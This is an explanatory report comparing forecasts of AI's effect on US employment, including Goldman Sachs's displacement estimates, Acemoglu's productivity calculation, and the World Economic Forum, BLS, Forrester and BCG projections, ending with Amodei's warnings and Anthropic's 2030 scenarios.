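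In either case, the current pace is far below the average the forecast needs. In April, Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) put the net drag from AI at about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. That figure subtracts jobs gained where AI helps workers, so it is not directly comparable with the 125,000 a month the forecast needs, but the gap is very wide. Briggs suggested watching layoffs that employers attribute to AI as an early signal. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Dong's count of about 1,200 such layoffs in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, or roughly 5,000 a month. These counts miss layoffs that employers don't attribute to AI and vacancies they leave unfilled.

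### Layoffs that wait for a recession

The bank doesn't expect AI to displace workers at a steady pace. In the October note, Briggs traced the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary, machine operator and mechanic, back to the early 1980s. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the share held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returned to its earlier level.

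Briggs had suggested a reason in 2025. When business slows, companies that need to cut costs look first at jobs they already expected to automate within a few years. Managers have less reason to make those cuts during a boom.

Industry data show a similar pattern. Each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology usually raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when the national unemployment rate was rising.

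Briggs also examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Most were clerical, including typists, file clerks, telephone operators and bank tellers, but they also included dock workers and meter readers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25 percent in the five years after the technology arrived, and by nearly 60 percent among photo processors, whose work digital cameras made unnecessary. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by an extra 4 percent for every percentage point that national unemployment rose over those five years, so a recession that added three points to unemployment would mean an extra fall of about 12 percent. Because Briggs chose occupations that technology had hit especially hard, the 25 percent is closer to an upper limit for the most exposed jobs than to a forecast for office work in general.

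This history also suggests that job losses should show up mainly as more people leaving their jobs. Separation rates rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 points a year, while hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Lichtenberg reports that AI's effect so far has instead been weak hiring, with layoffs still at about 1 percent of payrolls. The main wave of job losses may be yet to come, as Briggs thinks, or employers may be adjusting to AI differently than they did to earlier technologies, by not replacing people who leave.

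In their outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg quotes, Goldman's economists wrote that 2026 had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, "but the layoff rate instead remained historically low". They expected one more year of low hiring and low firing, with no recession, before AI displacement had a larger effect. The early effects have been small, as the bank expected, but its 9 percent estimate remains untested.

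The forecast will also be hard to test while the economy keeps growing, because it allows for few layoffs during an expansion. Evidence for the recession pattern is limited too, since it covers only a handful of downturns, one of which began with a pandemic, and factories lose many jobs in recessions even without new machines. The stronger sign of automation is that routine jobs did not recover afterwards, although moving production abroad could have had the same effect. The next recession should provide a better test. If AI is widely used by then and exposed office jobs shrink no faster than others, that would cast serious doubt on the bank's account.

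### Why the bank expects people to find new work

Briggs said on the June podcast that he was "really not concerned that we're going to see permanent job losses" in the long run. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Creating jobs 5 percent faster would add 1.5 million a year, which matches the average number of workers displaced each year if 15 million are displaced over a decade. Briggs expects the extra jobs to come from new occupations, which account for most job growth since 1940, and from the spending that higher productivity makes possible. Some of these jobs have already appeared, with employment in construction trades connected with data centres up by 216,000 since 2022, though that is small next to 15 million.

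Hatzius likewise expects large gross job losses but is not very worried about total employment. In Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026), he thought the country could lose one or two million jobs a year, "maybe more", without a job apocalypse. In a later talk for Goldman Sachs wealth-management clients, he guessed that unemployment in ten years would be close to its current 4.1 percent. Even if unemployment stays near that rate, the share of adults with jobs could still fall permanently.

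The 5 percent calculation is reasonable as an average over ten years. But the bank's research on recessions suggests that displacement will come in bursts, when employers are creating fewer jobs. If four million people lost their jobs to AI in a two-year slump, new jobs that appeared five years later would come too late for many of them.

*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study in which the bank's economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans in two generations. People who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. In a recession, the gap between them and other displaced workers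 widened by about three weeks of unemployment and five percentage points in the risk of leaving the labour force. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers, partly because they changed occupations more readily.

Early signs from AI are similar. Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (October 2026) that the workers affected were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. Their next job was often exposed to AI too, so some may be displaced twice.

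The economy may also create too few new jobs to replace those lost. The 2023 paper included research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that since the 1980s technology had displaced workers faster than it created new tasks for them. Acemoglu, whose estimate of near-term job losses is below 2 to 4 percent, said on the bank's podcast that no general economic law ensures that as many jobs are created as destroyed. Total employment still grew over those decades, but Acemoglu pointed out that the share of men without a college degree who had jobs fell considerably. The same could happen to office workers even as the economy grows, and many of those affected would lose their jobs permanently.

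The bank's optimism depends on people remaining better than machines at some kinds of work. Briggs and Dong stated that condition in January 2026, in a passage that AEI quotes, when they said they doubted that a rise in unemployment would last. Briggs had said in 2025 that the analysis leaves out artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do nearly any mental work a person can. Briggs had no strong view on how close it was, but expected it to replace more labour and disrupt employment more severely. The historical ratio of 0.6 comes from machines that took over some tasks and left people better at many others, so it offers little guidance to what would happen if people lost that advantage.

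## Acemoglu's low estimate and the speed of adoption

Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise American productivity by about 15 percent once employers have widely adopted it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, expects less than 1 percent over ten years. People who think AI will change work slowly usually cite his paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025; working paper 2024). Even the mildest of Anthropic's three scenarios, in Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), has a slightly larger effect than Acemoglu's estimate. His result depends heavily on a figure of 23 percent from a study of image recognition.

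### From 20 percent of work to 4.6 percent

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up many small savings across an economy:

**share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks = gain in productivity**

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

For the first term, Acemoglu used ratings of what AI of GPT-4's generation could do. About 20 percent of US work was exposed, with tasks weighted by the wages paid for them. Acemoglu then assumed that employers would find 23 percent of that work profitable to automate within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of tasks (20 percent × 23 percent).

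For the second term, Acemoglu averaged the labour savings from early trials in which workers used AI, and got 27 percent. Labour is a little over half the cost of the work, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no clear measure of success. Allowing for them lowered the gain to 0.53 percent.

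The 4.6 percent is a share of tasks, though people sometimes misread it as a share of jobs. It could mean just under two hours of everyone's forty-hour week, or all the work of a few occupations. If demand stays fixed, it sets a rough limit on job loss. If AI took over the affected tasks completely, employers would need 4.6 percent less labour, the work of about 7.5 million of the 162.8 million people employed in March 2026. If AI saved only 27 percent of the labour in those tasks, as in the trials, employers would need 1.2 percent less, the work of about 2 million people.

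*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) puts Acemoglu's forecast for total output at a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over the decade. Goldman Sachs's historical ratio is 0.6 percent of workers displaced for each percentage point of productivity gain. Applying that ratio to the forecast suggests that roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of workers might be displaced, or about 0.9 to 1.6 million people.

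### Where the 23 percent comes from

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked when a computer vision system costs less than the workers who do the same task. They identified 420 tasks in O\*NET that computer vision could do, such as checking products for defects or reading medical scans. They surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate the work had to be, then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate. They counted a task as worth automating if the system would cost a firm less over five years than the labour it replaced.

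One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6 percent of a baker's time, so automating it would save around $14,000 a year. A typical system costs about $1.8 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. A company would need about 220 such bakers to break even on those engineering costs alone.

Most American firms are too small to automate much of their vision work profitably. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of it. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming, and only 23 percent of that pay went to tasks that were worth automating.

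Even for computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues meant the 23 percent to describe only "today's costs", for systems that each firm built for itself. Acemoglu used it as the share that would be profitable within ten years, although they had separately modelled how the share would rise as costs fell. In their model, machines would be cheaper for half of vision work by 2026 if system costs halved every year, but the share would still be below half in 2042 if costs fell by 10 percent a year.

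The figure also depends heavily on who pays for the system. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it rose to 49 percent. When they assumed that one system could do a given task for the whole country, it rose to 88 percent. They doubted that this much sharing would come soon, because firms guard their data, resist change and are expensive to win as customers.

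*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues in the same MIT group, also covers partial automation, in which firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often cheaper than full automation because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For a simple choice between two categories, a small system could replace about 80 percent of the labour and a medium-sized one 91 percent. With 500 categories, the shares fell to 35 and 75 percent.

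Under these assumptions, firms building their own systems would automate only 10.8 percent of vision work, and most of that only partially. If firms in the same narrow industry shared systems, the figure would rise to 96.7 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome. Their results support this when firms build their own systems, but if the whole economy shared one system per task, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8 percent of vision work.

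### Recalculating for language models

Language models are much closer to the shared case. A bakery can rent the same model as a bank, and the developer spreads the cost of training it over all its customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected their approach to apply to language models too, but noted that language skills carry over between settings better than vision skills do and that firms often already have the text needed to adapt a model.

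Each firm still bears the costs of making a model work with its own records and software and deciding what the model may see. Wan and colleagues used a language model to simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot. Apart from chatbots' inherent limits, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and proprietary systems. Even so, the right share for language models is probably well above 23 percent, but nobody has measured it as carefully as the MIT group measured the share for vision.

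The table keeps Acemoglu's other figures and changes only the share worth automating.

| Share of exposed work worth automating | Share of all tasks | Work involved, in US jobs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 4.6% | 7.5 million | 0.66% |
| 50% | 10% | 16 million | 1.4% |
| 80% | 16% | 26 million | 2.3% |

The third column is an amount of work, not a forecast of job losses.

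Even at 80 percent, the productivity gain is far below Goldman Sachs's 15 percent, so the cost threshold explains only part of the disagreement. The other two inputs also date from the time of GPT-4. Acemoglu combined a 23 percent share from a study of machines replacing workers with a 27 percent saving from trials of AI helping workers. If AI does a task alone, it should save much more than 27 percent of the labour.

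If 40 percent of work is exposed, 80 percent of that is worth automating, and AI saves 80 percent of the labour involved, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 14 percent, close to the bank's figure. Nobody has shown that these inputs are right, but an economist who believes them can accept Acemoglu's method and still reject his low estimate.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's. Their estimate is based on similar ratings of GPT-4. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework with its own measure of exposure. Karger and colleagues report its result as a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which is still modest.

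### Cheaper models and longer tasks

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the vision study assumed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

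The decline for a given level of performance slows over time, from 75-fold a year at first to about 5-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual rate lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year. Either rate is far faster than the vision study's most rapid scenario, a halving each year.

However, these prices cover only running the model. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a year on AI and $200,000 on connecting it to its systems and checking its work (invented figures). If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the total drops 18 percent, from $250,000 to about $204,000. After that, the firm could save much more only by cutting the other $200,000. Svanberg and colleagues made the same point about vision systems, where engineering was already the larger cost for most firms.

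More capable AI could also reduce those other costs. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can write some of the software that connects a model to a firm's records. The research organisation METR tracks their progress by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as 50 percent. GPT-4's 50 percent horizon was a few minutes. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

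An AI that completes a task half the time still leaves people a lot of work, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, checking the agent's version takes two, and the person redoes any failed attempt from scratch. At 50 percent reliability, the person spends an average of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours, a saving of a quarter. At 80 percent the average is 3.6 hours, and at 99 percent it is about 2.1 hours, nearly all of it checking. Beyond that point, a more reliable agent saves little more time unless the employer also trusts it enough to check less.

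Employers may have good reason to keep checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The S-shaped curve of adoption

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts join. Plotted over time, the share of users looks like a stretched S. Early adopters take the largest risks, and their experience, along with falling prices, persuades others to follow. The simplest version of the curve is

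**share adopted = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))**

where *t* is the date, *m* is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and *k* sets the speed.

Forecasting from the early part of the adoption curve is difficult because slow and fast adoption look much alike there. Joseph Briggs estimates that 23 percent of US establishments used AI in October 2026. If all of them eventually do, the ratio of users to non-users on this curve grows by the same factor each year. If that ratio doubles every two years, about 90 percent of establishments will use AI by October 2036. If it doubles every four years, 63 percent will. The share that will eventually use AI is also uncertain, since some businesses may never have much use for it.

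Much of the delay comes from reorganisation. Factories gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt around them. Similarly, an insurer that uses AI to assess claims has to change who approves payments, what staff do and how customers appeal. Managers may resist these changes, as may the staff whose jobs are at stake. New firms have less to reorganise, so some of the change may come from new firms taking business from older ones.

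Liability and regulation both slow adoption. An accountant who signs accounts drafted by AI is still responsible for any errors, so she has to check the work or accept the risk. Regulations may also require a licensed person to make certain decisions, or restrict where a hospital can send patient records. Better models don't remove these requirements, although a long record of safe use might persuade regulators to relax them.

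*The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers behind the vision study, describes two phases of adoption. Firms would first automate what is already profitable, causing an initial wave of disruption. A slower phase would follow, dependent on new business models or large falls in cost. Language models arrived with both, which is a reason to doubt that the second phase will be as slow as the researchers expected.

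### How many firms and workers use AI

Adoption looks fast or slow depending on whether a survey counts people, firms or hours. The share of people using generative AI has grown faster than it did for the personal computer or the internet. In a national survey in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The figure was about 20 percent for the personal computer at a similar point after the IBM PC's release in 1981, and about 30 percent for the internet at a similar point after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

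The comparison favours AI because people could try a chatbot for free on a device they already owned, whereas a personal computer in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars. The number of people who have tried a chatbot is also a poor measure of how much of their work it does. About 37 percent of workers in the 2025 survey used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it in less than 6 percent of all working hours.

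Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that fewer than 4 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 percent in mid-2025. Adoption seems to have sped up since, given Briggs's figure of 23 percent for October 2026, though that figure may count a wider range of uses. The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers affected, because large employers adopt first. Svanberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms employed 18 percent of workers.

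There is also a large gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Wan and colleagues estimate that in 47 percent of occupations, workers could do at least half of their tasks considerably faster with a language model. Use of Anthropic's model Claude was low for 79 percent of the tasks where they predicted large time savings. Some of those workers may use other companies' models, and the time savings are simulated. Still, the gap is wide enough that AI's effect on jobs could grow for years even if the models stopped improving.

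### Faster coding, few extra releases

Even when AI makes a task much faster, adopting it may not raise output much. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Writing code is only one step in making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use the result, and these steps limit the gain from faster coding. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the work behind each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total work per release falls from 100 to 64 + 36/2.8 ≈ 77, so the same team can produce about 30 percent more releases. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the team could produce only 56 percent more unless the other work also got faster.

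Such bottlenecks support Acemoglu's caution about productivity. They are less reassuring about jobs, because output can rise a little while the work needed for one step falls a lot. If an employer wanted 30 percent more releases, and each needed as much code as before, coding would take about 46 percent (1.3/2.8) of the hours it used to. The employer might move programmers to review and testing, where the bottleneck now is, or it might hire fewer of them. If agents learn to review and test reliably too, output could rise much faster, but the programmers who had moved to that work would lose it.

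## Forecasts to 2030 and 2035 that count new jobs too

Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs both start from productivity and work out its effect on jobs. Other forecasters go through the economy one occupation at a time, and some count new jobs as well as lost ones. The best-known of these forecasts is from the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Its *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts that large economic and social trends will eliminate 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million, a net gain of 78 million. The Forum bases the forecast on a survey of large employers.

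### How much of the 92 and 170 million is AI

Employers surveyed by the Forum attributed about 10 percent of the job losses they expected and 6 percent of the gains to AI and information processing.

| Trend | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider digital access | 19 million | 9 million | +10 million |
| AI and information processing | 11 million | 9 million | +2 million |
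| Ageing and shrinking workforces | 11 million | 7 million | +4 million |
| Rising cost of living | 4 million | 3 million | +1 million |
| Slower economic growth | 2 million | 3 million | −1 million |
| All trends, including others not listed here | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

Among the other trends, growing working-age populations add a net 9 million jobs, climate change adds 8 million, and trade restrictions, subsidies and geopolitical conflict add 5 million. Robots and autonomous machines remove a net 5 million.

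Farmworkers alone gain 35 million jobs, nearly half the net total. The Forum attributes this growth mainly to efforts to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, but this is hard to reconcile with its estimate that climate change adds only 8 million jobs across all occupations.

The headlines left out most of this detail. *AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030*, a news story reposted by Kowatek, credited AI with all 170 million new jobs. It also noted that CNN had led with a gloomier finding from the same survey, that 40 percent of companies planned to cut staff where AI could automate tasks.

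### From 1,043 employers to 1.18 billion employees

The World Economic Forum surveyed 1,043 companies between May and September 2024, aiming for those with at least 500 staff. Each company named up to five main roles it expected to grow and up to five it expected to shrink, and estimated by how much. The Forum averaged the answers for each role and multiplied the average by the number of employees in that role worldwide, using data from the International Labour Organization. For example, if companies expected an average cut of 10 percent in clerks, and the world had 50 million clerks (invented figures), the forecast would be 5 million lost jobs.

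The companies employed 14.1 million people, so each of their employees represents about 84 workers in the global total. The survey excludes small firms and informal work. Even among formal employees, the Forum had enough answers only for roles held by 1.18 billion of the 2.76 billion people. It had no occupational data for China and assumed that the country's mix of jobs matched the world's. The farmworker forecast applies the expectations of large companies to an occupation of more than 200 million people.

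The Forum's 2023 edition used a similar survey and forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, with 69 million created and 83 million displaced. The swing to a gain of 78 million in the 2025 edition overstates the change in outlook, because the net figure is a fairly small difference between two large, uncertain ones. The 2023 forecast also covered only 673 million employees. As a share of the jobs covered, the forecast moved from a loss of 2 percent to a gain of 7 percent, and a different mix of occupations could explain much of that shift. Without farmworkers, the 2025 gain falls from 78 million to 43 million.

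Employers also changed their forecast for graphic designers. In 2023 they expected a moderate increase in these jobs, but in 2025 they put them just outside the ten fastest-declining roles.

Employer surveys have more general weaknesses as forecasts. A personnel director probably knows whether her company plans to close a call centre next year, but she is guessing about 2030 and doesn't know what competitors will do. If every company expects to win customers from the others, their hiring plans add up to too many jobs. The surveys also leave out companies that don't exist yet.

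Employers may also plan to replace staff with AI before they are able to. *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, from the research firm Forrester, describes clients whose chief executives want to replace a fifth of their staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, the client has no working system ready to take over the jobs. The Forum's survey is therefore better evidence of which jobs large employers expect to shrink than of how many will disappear. Its answers also predate two years of rapid progress in AI.

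### The US government's projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour statistics agency, projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations every year, without relying on employers' expectations. The latest edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that total employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, a gain of 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade.

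The bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so its forecast can't show whether AI will reduce total employment. The bureau projects how many people will want to work, subtracts a small number who will be between jobs, and assumes that everyone else is employed. Even if AI eliminated ten million jobs, this method would count those workers as employed elsewhere.

The bureau also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster.

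The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for AI one occupation at a time. It first projects employment in each industry, then divides it among occupations. Its analysts raise or lower an occupation's share where they see a lasting change in demand. In the 2024–34 projections, they lowered the share for claims adjusters because they expected software and AI to automate much of the work, and raised it for software developers because they expected more products to need software.

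Analysts make such changes only when the evidence is convincing. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) give two older examples in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*. In the early 2000s, when digital cameras were already replacing film, the bureau projected that employment of photo processors would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, but it fell by two-thirds. In the 2010s the bureau made no allowance for self-driving trucks because it judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay them, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

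The table gives some of the changes in the latest edition, including figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

| Kind of work | Occupation or group | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar | Data entry keyers | −25.5% |
| White-collar | Bank tellers | −13.2% |
| White-collar | General secretaries and administrative assistants | −6.0% |
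| White-collar | Customer service representatives | −5.3% |
| White-collar | All computer and mathematical occupations | +7.3% |
| White-collar | Data scientists | +34.6% |
| Blue-collar | Sewing machine operators | −15.1% |
| Blue-collar | Hand packers | −5.0% |
| Blue-collar | All production occupations | −0.4% |
| Blue-collar | Solar panel installers | +36.5% |

Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group. Most physical work is projected to do better. In its previous edition, for 2024–34, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would grow 5.2 percent in construction and 4.1 percent in transport and material moving. The largest gains are in care, with 847,300 more home health and personal care aides by 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

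TechInformed points out that the bureau rates both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed to AI, yet expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent.

### How accurate the bureau has been

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the bureau's projections for 2014–24 with what happened. The bureau correctly predicted whether employment would rise or fall in 19 of 22 major occupational groups (86 percent). Only four groups shrank, so predicting growth in every group would have been right for 18. Average growth was 12.9 percent, about twice the 6.5 percent projected, largely because of the recoveries from the 2008 recession and the pandemic.

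The bureau does modestly better than a harder benchmark, which assumes that every occupation keeps its current share of employment. Its projections for detailed occupations had about 7 percent less total error and were closer for 475 of 820 occupations.

As with photo processors, the bureau correctly projected a decline in office and administrative work but badly underestimated its speed. It projected that the group's share of employment would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, while its error figures imply a fall of about 2.1. The bureau's projection was still much more accurate than the simple rule's.

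Something similar may be happening again. In 2024 there were 2.81 million customer service representatives, and the bureau projected 2.66 million by 2034. The new edition puts the 2025 number at 2.67 million, so nearly all of the projected ten-year fall happened in one year. The number of general secretaries was also already below its projected 2034 level in 2025.

The number of claims adjusters, by contrast, rose. The bureau expected AI to reduce it from 356,100 to 337,900 by 2034, but a year later it was 376,100. One year's change can include survey error, and these totals don't show what caused the increase. But they suggest that a ten-year projection for a single occupation can be out of date within a year, in either direction.

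### Forrester's 10.4 million

Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate 6.1 percent of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. It describes these losses as "structural and permanent", unlike the 8.7 million jobs lost in the recession that began in 2007, which it calls cyclical. The figure is a gross loss and does not subtract new jobs.

The 10.4 million also includes jobs lost to older kinds of automation. Forrester attributes half of the losses to generative AI and the agents built on it, up from 29 percent in its 2023 forecast. That half is about 5.2 million jobs, or 3 percent of total employment. It averages roughly a million jobs a year over five years, fewer than the average of 1.5 million a year that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over a decade.

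Forrester's press release *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* wrongly describes the figure as 6 percent of "total US job losses". More than 60 million Americans leave or lose a job every year, so 6 percent of all job losses would be a very different number.

Forrester sells research and advice to companies. It says publicly that AI will change far more jobs than it eliminates, and it advises companies to invest in training and in measuring how ready their staff are for AI, which it offers its own way to measure. The 10.4 million figure may still be right, but outsiders can't check how the firm arrived at it because only clients can read the full forecast.

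### Boston Consulting Group's 10 to 15 percent

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) has a similar interest, since it advises companies on reorganising around AI, but it has published enough of its method for others to follow. Based on employment in January 2026, it estimated that AI could eliminate 10 to 15 percent of US jobs, or about 16 to 25 million.

BCG divided 165 million jobs into about 1,500 roles and estimated how much of the working time in each role AI could automate. It set aside roles below 40 percent, which left 43 percent of all jobs. It then asked whether AI was more likely to replace or help people in the remaining roles, and whether lower costs would bring in more customers. Two groups of roles lose jobs:

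- **Substituted roles**, 12 percent of all jobs, where AI replaces people and demand is limited. Examples are call centre representatives and some financial analysts.
- **Divergent roles**, also 12 percent, where AI replaces people but demand can grow. Examples are insurance sales agents and IT support technicians.

For substituted roles, BCG counts the automatable share of the jobs as vulnerable. For divergent roles it multiplies the result by a further factor of between 0.5 and 1, to allow for rising demand:

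**(12% × automatable share) + (12% × automatable share × 0.5 to 1) = share of jobs vulnerable**

An average automatable share of 60 percent gives 10.8 to 14.4 percent, close to BCG's range.

The formula doesn't account for the cost of automation or how many employers adopt it. BCG acknowledges that it can't predict the speed of adoption, and it dates the losses inconsistently, putting them "five years from now", or perhaps later, in one passage and within four to five years in another. The demand factor can reduce losses but can't turn them into gains, and BCG expects a "meaningful" number of new jobs but doesn't estimate how many. So the 10 to 15 percent figure is closer to an upper limit on what AI of early 2026 could displace than to a forecast of net job loss.

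That limit could rise as AI improves. BCG put software engineers among the roles that AI helps, because people still had to design systems and check the results. It said the occupation might move to the divergent group if AI became good at both. The analysis also leaves out robots, apart from self-driving vehicles.

BCG's formula implies far larger job losses in call centres than the government projects. It removes at least 40 percent of the jobs in every substituted role, because each of those roles is at least 40 percent automatable. For the 2.67 million customer service representatives, a roughly equivalent occupation, that would be more than a million jobs in about five years. The bureau projects a loss of 141,800 in ten years. If the fall of about 148,000 between 2024 and 2025 were repeated every year, the five-year loss would be 740,000, which is nearer to BCG's figure than to the bureau's.

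### One loss, four headlines

As an example with invented figures, suppose a country has 170 million jobs and AI eliminates 10 million of them over ten years. Four forecasters agree on that loss but count different new jobs.

| New jobs counted | Number | Net change | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −10 million | AI to wipe out 10 million jobs |
| Building and running AI | 2 million | −8 million | AI to destroy five jobs for every one it creates |
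| Also jobs created because AI makes goods and services cheaper | 8 million | −2 million | AI to cost 2 million jobs |
| Also jobs created by ageing, population growth and other trends | 16 million | +6 million | Economy to add 6 million jobs despite AI |

Forrester's figure belongs in the first row. BCG's nearly fits there too, but it includes a small allowance for demand. The World Economic Forum's 78 million belongs in the last row, although many people read it as if it belonged in the third.

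The third row comes closest to AI's own effect on employment. An ageing country would need more care workers with or without AI, so crediting those jobs to AI overstates its benefit to employment. They still matter to people who have lost their jobs, who can apply for any vacancy, whatever created it.

The bureau projects 847,300 new care aide jobs, more than the 752,100 office jobs it expects to be lost. But a bookkeeper who loses her job could remain out of work if she is unable or unwilling to do physical care work, or can't accept what it pays.

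## Amodei's warning and Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The best-known warning from inside the AI industry depends on whether displaced office workers can find other work. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the news site Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. In September 2026 Anthropic published an economic model with three scenarios for 2030, and unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the most extreme one.

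### What Amodei said, and when

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives both figures and the dates in the reporters' words, not Amodei's. In the closest direct quotation, he describes a possible future in which AI has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant 20 percent of people who want to work, since 40.8 percent of American adults had no job in March 2026, including retired people and students.

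Amodei's forecast of one to five years from May 2025 covers May 2026 to May 2030. An unemployment rate of 4 percent in November 2026 means the earliest date was too early, but the forecast could still come true by the end of that period.

Amodei repeated the forecast for entry-level jobs, with the same dates, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complained that some people had missed the dates and thought he was describing the present. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

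In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic event for the financial industry, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time, and they become about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported this as a change of story and suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found the warning too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

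The change was smaller than it looked, because Amodei had already used the 90 percent example in January, when he described how machines took over farming. At first they made farmers more productive, and farm employment collapsed only once machines could do almost everything. So the example describes a middle stage, which could still end in heavy job losses. In May he also repeated that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore disrupt the economy.

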